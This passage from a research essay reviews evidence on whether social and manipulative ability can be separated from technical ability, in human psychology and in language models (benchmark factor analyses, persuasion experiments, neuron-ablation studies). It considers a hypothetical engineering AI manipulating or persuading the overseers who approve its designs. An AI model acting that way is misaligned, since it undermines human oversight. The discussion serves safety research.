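However, wanting to deceive people doesn't seem to make anyone good at it. In *Good Liars Are Neither 'Dark' Nor Self-Deceptive*, Wright, Berry and colleagues (2015) repeated the lying competition with 75 people. Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy had no significant correlation with how hard a person's lies were to detect. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Dark Triad and Work Behavior*, O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues combined 245 samples and found that Machiavellianism and psychopathy were associated with poorer job performance. This is weaker evidence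 about manipulation, since someone can do a job badly and still be good at manipulating people.

### Psychopathy and understanding without concern

A manipulator has to know what the victim thinks but doesn't have to care how the victim feels. *An Examination of the Motives for Attributing and Interpreting Deception* explains that researchers divide theory of mind in a similar way, into a cognitive side, which is working out thoughts and beliefs, and an affective side, which is working out feelings. Concern for the other person is separate from both. In the curtain story, a listener could realize that the friend doesn't know who chose the curtains and that the remark hurts, and still not mind.

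Psychopathy suggests that people can lack much of this concern and still work out what others are thinking. People with strong psychopathic traits by definition lack remorse and empathy, but their general intelligence is close to normal and many deceive and charm others. In the 2015 lying competition, people with more of these traits were no worse than others at detecting lies (a correlation of −0.06).

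This evidence is indirect. The participants in that study were healthy volunteers who described themselves on a questionnaire, not people with a clinical diagnosis. As a group they detected lies no better than chance, so the task was unlikely to reveal a deficit. People who understand others poorly can also lie without concern. *An Examination of the Motives for Attributing and Interpreting Deception* mentions a patient with frontotemporal dementia who lied pathologically and didn't seem to care, possibly because the disease had weakened theory of mind.

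Research on ordinary people gives better evidence that understanding and kindness are separate. Fe and colleagues reviewed earlier research and found that theory of mind had little or no relation to altruism, empathy or reciprocity. They conclude that theory of mind is a skill that people use according to what they already want. By the same reasoning, teaching a machine to predict when a lie would hurt its overseers wouldn't by itself give it a reason not to lie.

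### Interest, aversion and practice

Many people who choose engineering prefer working with things to working with people. In Hendel and Brysbaert's study, this preference was almost unrelated to how well people recognized emotions, but it may have more effect on what they practice. Someone who spends every evening rebuilding engines gets few chances to learn how to win an argument or calm an angry customer.

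Practice may matter for deception too. In the 2015 study, people who considered lying more acceptable told lies that were harder to detect (a correlation of 0.25). Wright and colleagues suggest that these people lie more often and so get better at it. Participants' own reports of guilt and anxiety gave little support to another explanation, that these people feel less guilt and so give less away. The correlation could be due to chance, because the researchers checked 20 correlations between personality and performance, and about one in 20 would look significant even if there were no real relationship.

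People differ in how much they practice lying. The 2012 paper cites research in which about 5% of people told roughly half of all lies.

Some people may avoid manipulation because they dislike it, as Byrnes believes some autistic people do. Bagnall and colleagues report some support for this. Some autistic adults have said that lying makes them anxious and physically uncomfortable, and some autistic adolescents say they value honesty for its own sake.

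But Bagnall and colleagues' own study counts against a general aversion. They had 41 autistic and 41 non-autistic adults rate statements such as "I lie to stay out of arguments with people", and the two groups reported a similar inclination to lie, although the researchers had expected the autistic group to report less. With so few participants, they could have missed a small difference, and telling small social lies isn't the same as manipulating someone for gain. Byrnes's claim is also only about some autistic people, so a group average can't refute it.

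In both groups, people who found lying more acceptable were more inclined to lie. Among the autistic adults, this inclination also depended on how good they thought they were at lying and how quickly they could lie in a computer test. Ability and motive may therefore affect each other. People who find lying difficult may avoid it, get little practice, and go on finding it difficult.

### Why a harmless engineer says little about a machine

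Suppose an engineer has worked in the same office for 20 years and nobody has ever known her to manipulate anyone. She may not know how, or she may prefer to be left alone with her work, think manipulation is wrong, or fear for her reputation. If she has never tried, her record doesn't show how often she would succeed.

A machine may not share her reasons for not trying. Nothing in the human evidence suggests that skill at engineering brings a conscience, since intelligence is almost unrelated to the dark traits. If Byrnes is right that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to influence people, it would not need to be interested in them. An engineering system whose designs need human approval would have an obvious reason to influence the people who approve them.

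A machine could also make up for a lack of practice quickly. A person who tries to persuade ten people a day needs almost three years to reach 10,000 attempts. A thousand copies of a machine, each trying to persuade ten people, would make that many in a day. This would help the machine only if it learned from the results and the copies shared what they learned, and designers could prevent both.

Designers also have some influence over a machine's motives, whereas an employer can do little to change an engineer's character. If designers could reliably make a machine averse to manipulating people, as Byrnes hopes, it could understand people very well and still be safe to work with. Its good behavior would depend on that aversion holding up in untested situations.

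For the same reason, a machine's good behavior in ordinary use can't show that it is unable to manipulate people. Testers would have to give it a reason to try to manipulate volunteers, much as the £50 prizes gave Wright's participants a reason to lie as well as they could.

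## Whether language models show the same patterns

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn mainly by predicting text. They can take many of the same tests as people, and researchers can switch off chosen parts of a model and test it again.

Language models that do well on one kind of test usually do well on others, yet inside some models, largely different parts handle social and technical problems. These findings can both be true because a correlation across models, like one across people, doesn't show how any individual works.

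### One dimension behind most scores

Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of scored questions or tasks. Researchers can repeat Spearman's analysis on machines by treating each model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a mental test.

Studies of language models find a strong general factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one dimension accounted for 75% of the variation in the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports almost 70% for another collection of scores, with up to two smaller dimensions that chance alone would be unlikely to produce. Krakauer found 90%, but only for 19 models on five benchmarks. For human mental tests, Krakauer puts the usual figure at 40% to 60%.

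The best-known earlier analysis, by Ilić and Gignac in 2024, covered 591 models and 12 benchmarks. Krakauer reports that one dimension accounted for 66% of the variation. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) gives the average correlation between the benchmarks as 0.73. Ilić and Gignac thought this dimension reflected achievement more than intelligence, because it resembled acquired knowledge and they found little evidence of fluid intelligence.

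The research organization Epoch AI sorted benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other". The median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. Bryan and Mayer's average correlations for people differ much more, at 0.74 between two technical abilities and 0.29 between a technical ability and a social one.

However, Epoch AI's categories don't separate reasoning about people from reasoning about things. Epoch AI and Krakauer list almost no benchmarks that directly test understanding of people. Their general factor therefore has the same gap as Spearman's, whose six school measures also left out social ability.

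The closest evidence on social tests comes from comparing models' scores on different tests. *On Emergent Social World Models* (Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues, 2026) tested 48 models on theory of mind and on pragmatics, which is working out what a speaker means beyond the literal words. The two scores correlated at 0.68. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports nine models' scores on three theory-of-mind benchmarks, which correlate pairwise at 0.42, 0.57 and 0.72. Nine models is very few, and several are closely related. Still, all three correlations are higher than the highest among Montgomery's theory-of-mind tests for students, which was 0.27.

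### What the general factor may consist of

Among children aged 4 to 14, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because both increase with age. Model size could likewise make technical and social ability correlate. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* describes an analysis in which an ability labeled "comprehension" correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of the number of parameters, the numbers a model learns during training. If technical and social ability each correlated at 0.70 with size and had nothing else in common, they would correlate at 0.49 (0.70 × 0.70) across models of different sizes, but not among models of the same size.

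Data and money can have the same effect. A developer with ten times the budget can buy more computing power and more text on every subject, which will probably improve both mathematical and social scores. Release dates also push the correlations up, because some benchmarks cover both old and new models. One benchmark that Epoch AI uses has scores for models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Krakauer points out that developers also train their models to do well on the benchmarks they know about.

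The factor may have weakened as developers began to specialize. Krakauer found that one dimension accounted for 92% of the variation in scores on four benchmarks among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024. It accounted for 64% among four models from September 2024 onward, when models specialized in reasoning appeared. The later group is so small that the drop could be due to chance.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* offers two possible explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, one ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers pay to improve each one. The scores would look almost the same in both worlds. In the contingent world, the factor would be much like Pinker's overall car rating.

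Epoch AI sees slight evidence for the contingent world, in which a model's skills depend on what its developer focuses on. The general dimension accounted for about half of the variation in its data. A second, barely significant dimension distinguished Anthropic's Claude models, which were good at carrying out tasks on a computer but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. Anthropic had concentrated on coding tasks of that kind, but this didn't also make its models exceptional at mathematics. If social ability is similar, a model may not gain much of it unless its developer works on it.

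### How well models do on social tests

By late 2026, AI systems had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Social tests offer no equivalent achievement, because their designers already have an answer to every question.

Language models score high on these tests. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave five standard tests to six models, including ChatGPT-4 and DeepSeek V3. The models averaged 81% correct, while people in the tests' original studies averaged 56%. ChatGPT-4 also wrote new items for each test, which the researchers tried out on 467 people. Developers have since released much stronger models, so models can probably now score above 81%.

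These results do not show that models are less advanced socially than mathematically, because the human comparisons differ. Solving an open problem means doing something the best mathematicians had failed to do, whereas the emotional intelligence tests compare models with ordinary participants. The tests may also suit language models unusually well, because models can learn from text the theories and opinions that determine many of the right answers.

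Some theory-of-mind scores also come from shortcuts. Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, found tasks on which a system could reach up to 99% accuracy by exploiting accidental patterns. Questions about beliefs were especially vulnerable. In a story like the one about Sally's marble, a program could answer correctly by recording where the marble was when Sally left, without a general concept of belief. Questions about intentions were less vulnerable because they require more than tracking what happened.

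### Whether training in mathematics and code carries over

Reasoning models write out a long chain of steps before they answer. Developers train them by rewarding correct answers to problems that a computer can check, such as math and programming problems. If this training improves reasoning in general, the models should also do better on social tests.

Gong and colleagues compared reasoning models with ordinary models from the same families. One of their benchmarks asks about beliefs nested up to four levels deep, another uses conversations between characters, and the third covers a wide mix of beliefs, desires, emotions and intentions. The table gives the difference in accuracy between each reasoning model and its ordinary counterpart, in percentage points:

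| Comparison | Nested beliefs | Conversations | Wide mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini and GPT-4o | −6.0 | −3.0 | +0.6 |
| o3 and GPT-4o | +14.0 | −0.5 | +2.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 | −14.5 | −3.3 | +3.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on and off | −7.7 | −5.7 | +5.5 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on and off | +9.4 | −1.8 | +2.1 |

The average differences are −1.0, −2.9 and +2.8 points, so they almost cancel out. Wrong answers tended to be longer. Making o3 reason more on the nested beliefs lowered its accuracy from 84% to 69%. Gong and colleagues conclude that progress in mathematics and code doesn't fully transfer to theory of mind, and that long deliberation can hurt performance.

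A limit on answer length may explain part of this. Where they could, the researchers stopped each model after 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words), or roughly 8,000 to 10,000 characters in English. DeepSeek-R1's errors on the nested beliefs were concentrated at that length, so many may have been unfinished answers. When the researchers stopped Qwen3-8B's reasoning at 1,500 tokens and made it answer, its accuracy rose from 48% to 71%, compared with 56% without any reasoning. Reasoning therefore seems to help this model with nested beliefs, as long as it reaches an answer.

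De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn reached a more favorable conclusion in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026). They used established psychological tests and newly written stories that the models couldn't have seen in training. Changes in wording or in the details of a story disrupted reasoning models less than ordinary ones. The researchers think the reasoning models found the right answer more reliably, and doubt that they had acquired a new way of thinking about minds.

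Neither study isolates the effect of training in mathematics. DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 may differ in other ways, and the Qwen3 comparisons mostly show the effect of a model reasoning before it answers. A better test would be to take two copies of one model, train only one of them further on mathematics and code, and then give both the same social tests.

Zhong and colleagues trained models by rewarding correct answers to social questions. On tests without shortcuts, models that reasoned before answering did 7% better on average than similarly trained models that answered directly. The method developers use to improve models' mathematics can therefore also improve their theory of mind if the training includes social questions.

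### What makes a model persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) used experiments with 76,977 British adults to test whether models can change people's minds. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement before and after talking with one of 19 models instructed to persuade them. The researchers compared these participants' opinions with those of people who had no such conversation.

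Larger models were more persuasive. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used for a model's initial training added about 1.6 points of opinion change on a 100-point scale. But later training could have a bigger effect. Two versions of GPT-4o, which the researchers believe were about the same size, differed by 3.5 points when tested against each other. At 1.6 points per tenfold increase, getting the same gain from size alone would take roughly 160 times the computing power.

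The researchers also trained a separate model on more than 56,000 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the persuading model produced at least 12 possible replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the effect of a small 8-billion-parameter model from about 6 points to 9, about the same as the older of the two GPT-4o versions. The predictor is a human model in the sense used here, and it made the system more persuasive without enlarging the persuading model.

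Most of the persuasion, however, didn't seem to depend on detailed knowledge of the individual. Giving the models personal information, such as the participant's age, politics and reasons for their views, added only about 0.4 points. Telling the models to use plenty of facts and evidence worked better than telling them to tell stories or appeal to the person's moral values. A system that understands its overseers poorly might therefore still persuade them by making many plausible technical claims.

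Some of those claims were false, and the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Participants who believed a false claim were misled, though this doesn't show that the models intended to deceive them. The study measured political opinions, and its newest models date from early 2025, so it can't show how easily a current model could persuade an engineer to approve an unsafe design.

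### Neurons for social and technical problems

The best evidence that the two abilities can be separated inside a model comes from *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026). They studied six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks. Twenty tasks tested formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), nine tested physical reasoning, nine tested social reasoning and eight tested language.

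Each problem had two almost identical versions with different answers. In one social problem, Ali has just won a competition in one version and lost it in the other, so the answer changes from "joyful" to "sad". The researchers estimated how much each neuron (a small computing unit in the network) contributed to this change, then selected the most important 0.1% of neurons for each task. These sets overlapped by 12.9% on average for two tasks of the same kind, but by only 3.0% for tasks of different kinds.

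Next, the researchers disrupted the important neurons for one task by giving them the activity they would have had in the other version of the problem. They then measured how much accuracy fell on other tasks:

| Disrupted neurons | Average fall on other tasks of the same kind | Average fall on tasks of different kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 points | less than 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
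| Physical reasoning | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

Setting the neurons to zero gave similar results. The pattern holds in both directions, which the studies of brain damage never clearly showed for social and technical ability.

Vocabulary alone doesn't explain the separation. Han and colleagues ran the same analysis on GPT-2, an older model that couldn't solve the reasoning problems. GPT-2's neurons were divided between language and everything else, but not among the three kinds of reasoning, even though the model can represent the meanings of social and physical words.

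But disrupting the social neurons did little damage. The models averaged between 81% and 85% on each kind of task, so a fall of 7.9 points left them answering about three-quarters of the social questions correctly. Their social ability may be spread over many neurons, or the nine social tasks may have less in common than the formal ones, since judging whether an act is wrong is quite different from guessing whether someone is sad.

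Physical and formal reasoning also depended on mostly different neurons, although this report counts both as technical ability. A machine that is good at mathematics could therefore be poor at judging whether a tower of blocks will fall.

*Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) describes a model with a brain-like layout, in which units with similar functions cluster together. One cluster responded selectively to mathematics, and another responded to questions about what people think, though less selectively. Han and colleagues point out that this work didn't test whether the clusters overlapped or what disabling them would do.

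### Studies that failed to separate them

Earlier attempts to find social parts of a model were less successful. Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, borrowed a method from brain scanning. In 11 language models, they looked for units that responded more to stories about false beliefs than to ones about outdated photographs, and for units that responded more to hard arithmetic than to easy. They then disabled the top 1% of each kind.

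On all three theory-of-mind tests, disabling the arithmetic units did more damage than disabling the supposedly social ones. But disabling the least active units sometimes did more damage than disabling the most active ones, so the method probably failed to find the units that mattered. The result is therefore only weak evidence that theory of mind depends on general reasoning. A unit can respond strongly to a story without influencing the answer. Han and colleagues avoided this problem by selecting neurons by their estimated effect on the answer.

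Tsvilodub and colleagues applied a similar method to 20 models, using a much larger set of stories. Disabling the social units lowered scores on theory of mind and pragmatics but had no clear effect on basic language tests. But disabling a comparable set of units unrelated to the social stories did roughly three-quarters as much damage by the study's statistical measure. Disabling the social units also harmed entity tracking, the ability to keep track of things as they change or move.

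Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, looked for individual parameters, rather than whole units, that affect performance on false-belief tests. Altering as little as 0.001% of a model's parameters lowered its scores on these tests, while altering random parameters had no such effect. But the altered models were also worse at copying a sequence of text, and most of them did worse on a general knowledge exam. The parameters affect how a model keeps track of word order, so the lower false-belief scores do not show that these parameters form a separate social module.

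Both results suggest that models need a quite general ability to follow a story about beliefs: keeping track of who was in the room, what moved and which sentence came first. An engineering system also needs this ability, for example to remember which valve an operator has already closed, so designers couldn't safely remove it.

*How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria, 2026) shows how easy it is to overestimate separation. The paper examines Command A+, a mixture-of-experts model with 218 billion parameters. Such a model contains many small subnetworks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. The researchers picked out six groups of experts that seemed to specialize in mathematics, code, general reasoning, Arabic, Chinese or Spanish.

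The researchers decided in advance that a group of experts would pass only if disabling it harmed its own specialty at least three times as much as any other, and more than disabling the same number of random experts did. Only the Arabic group clearly passed. Disabling the mathematics experts lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on mathematics problems and 11 on a broad exam. The mathematics test had only 25 problems, so the 16-point drop was four problems. The mathematics group looked more separate when the researchers measured the probability the model assigned to the correct solution.

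Salomone and colleagues didn't test a social group, so their study doesn't directly contradict Han and colleagues. They also removed whole experts, each of which contains many neurons. But their study shows that one way of measuring separation isn't enough. Han and colleagues' social result would be more convincing if it also held for long, unfamiliar stories and for conversations with real people.

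### Building the separation in

Designers can build separate parts into a model instead of waiting for them to emerge. In *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2025) built models with four experts, one each for language, logic, social reasoning and knowledge of the world. They started with small existing language models and made four copies of each layer, one for each expert. They trained the copies on about 3,000 examples, with each sentence assigned to one expert, and then trained the whole model on 939,000 general examples. The experts remained largely specialized after this second stage.

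In the models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, removing the logic expert sharply lowered scores on two mathematics benchmarks. Removing the social expert raised those scores slightly. This is about as close as any of these studies comes to what a designer of a socially weak engineering system would want, since the designer could remove the social expert without lowering the mathematics scores.

It is less clear how much social ability such a deletion would remove. The study's four reasoning benchmarks don't include a dedicated test of theory of mind. The logic expert also began as a copy of a network that had already learned from human text, so it may still contain much information about people. When AlKhamissi and colleagues searched for units that respond to stories about beliefs, they had trouble finding them specifically in the social expert, though less so in larger models.

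Removing the language expert significantly lowered scores on every benchmark, but disrupting the language neurons in Han and colleagues' study had almost no effect on reasoning. This may be because Han and colleagues disrupted only a tiny share of the neurons, while AlKhamissi and colleagues removed an entire expert. A machine can't solve a written engineering problem if it can't read the question, so even a system without a social part would probably need some command of human language or another way to receive its tasks.

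### Why brains and models might divide the work alike

People have broadly similar brains and probably inherit some of the machinery for understanding others. A language model starts with no social instincts, and it learns about both arithmetic and hurt feelings by adjusting its parameters to predict text. If people and models still show a similar division between technical and social skills, the reason may lie in the problems themselves.

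Han and colleagues suggest that keeping skills separate prevents them from interfering with each other. If the same neurons handled both algebra and emotions, a change that improved the algebra could spoil what the model had learned about emotions. One older theory is that brains use separate regions to save energy, since fewer neurons then need to be active at once. But energy use plays no part in how a language model learns, so saving energy can't be the only reason for separate parts.

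They compare this to wings, which evolved separately in birds and bats. The comparison is imperfect because the models learned from text that human brains produced. Physics textbooks and novels already divide the world into things and people to some extent, so models may have picked up part of the division from human culture. The tests with GPT-2 make it unlikely that vocabulary explains everything, but they can't rule out this wider influence.

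Also, the general factor in language models comes from differences in size and training budget, while the one in people comes from differences in genes, upbringing and schooling. A strong correlation between models' scores on different tests therefore doesn't confirm that human g has a single cause.

These results are all hard to apply to Hubinger's STEM AI, mainly because the models studied were trained on human text. They learned technical material alongside novels, arguments and advice columns, and, like the adults with brain damage, they lost abilities only after they had finished learning.

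A model that learns from very little human material would be a much better test. None of the models in these studies learns this way and has general engineering ability, so they can't show whether such a machine is possible. Epoch AI mentions AlphaGo, which was superhuman at the board game Go but useless for anything else. Go, like calendar calculation, is a narrow field with fixed rules, so AlphaGo's success is weak evidence about open-ended engineering.

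Removing human material from the training data would also be difficult, since even computer code is full of comments programmers wrote for each other. Researchers could train several models on the same technical material with different amounts of human material, then test whether they were equally good at engineering and how well each predicted people. They could then give each model a small amount of ordinary human writing. If the model that was worst at predicting people caught up almost immediately, its lack of social ability would offer little protection once it had access to people.
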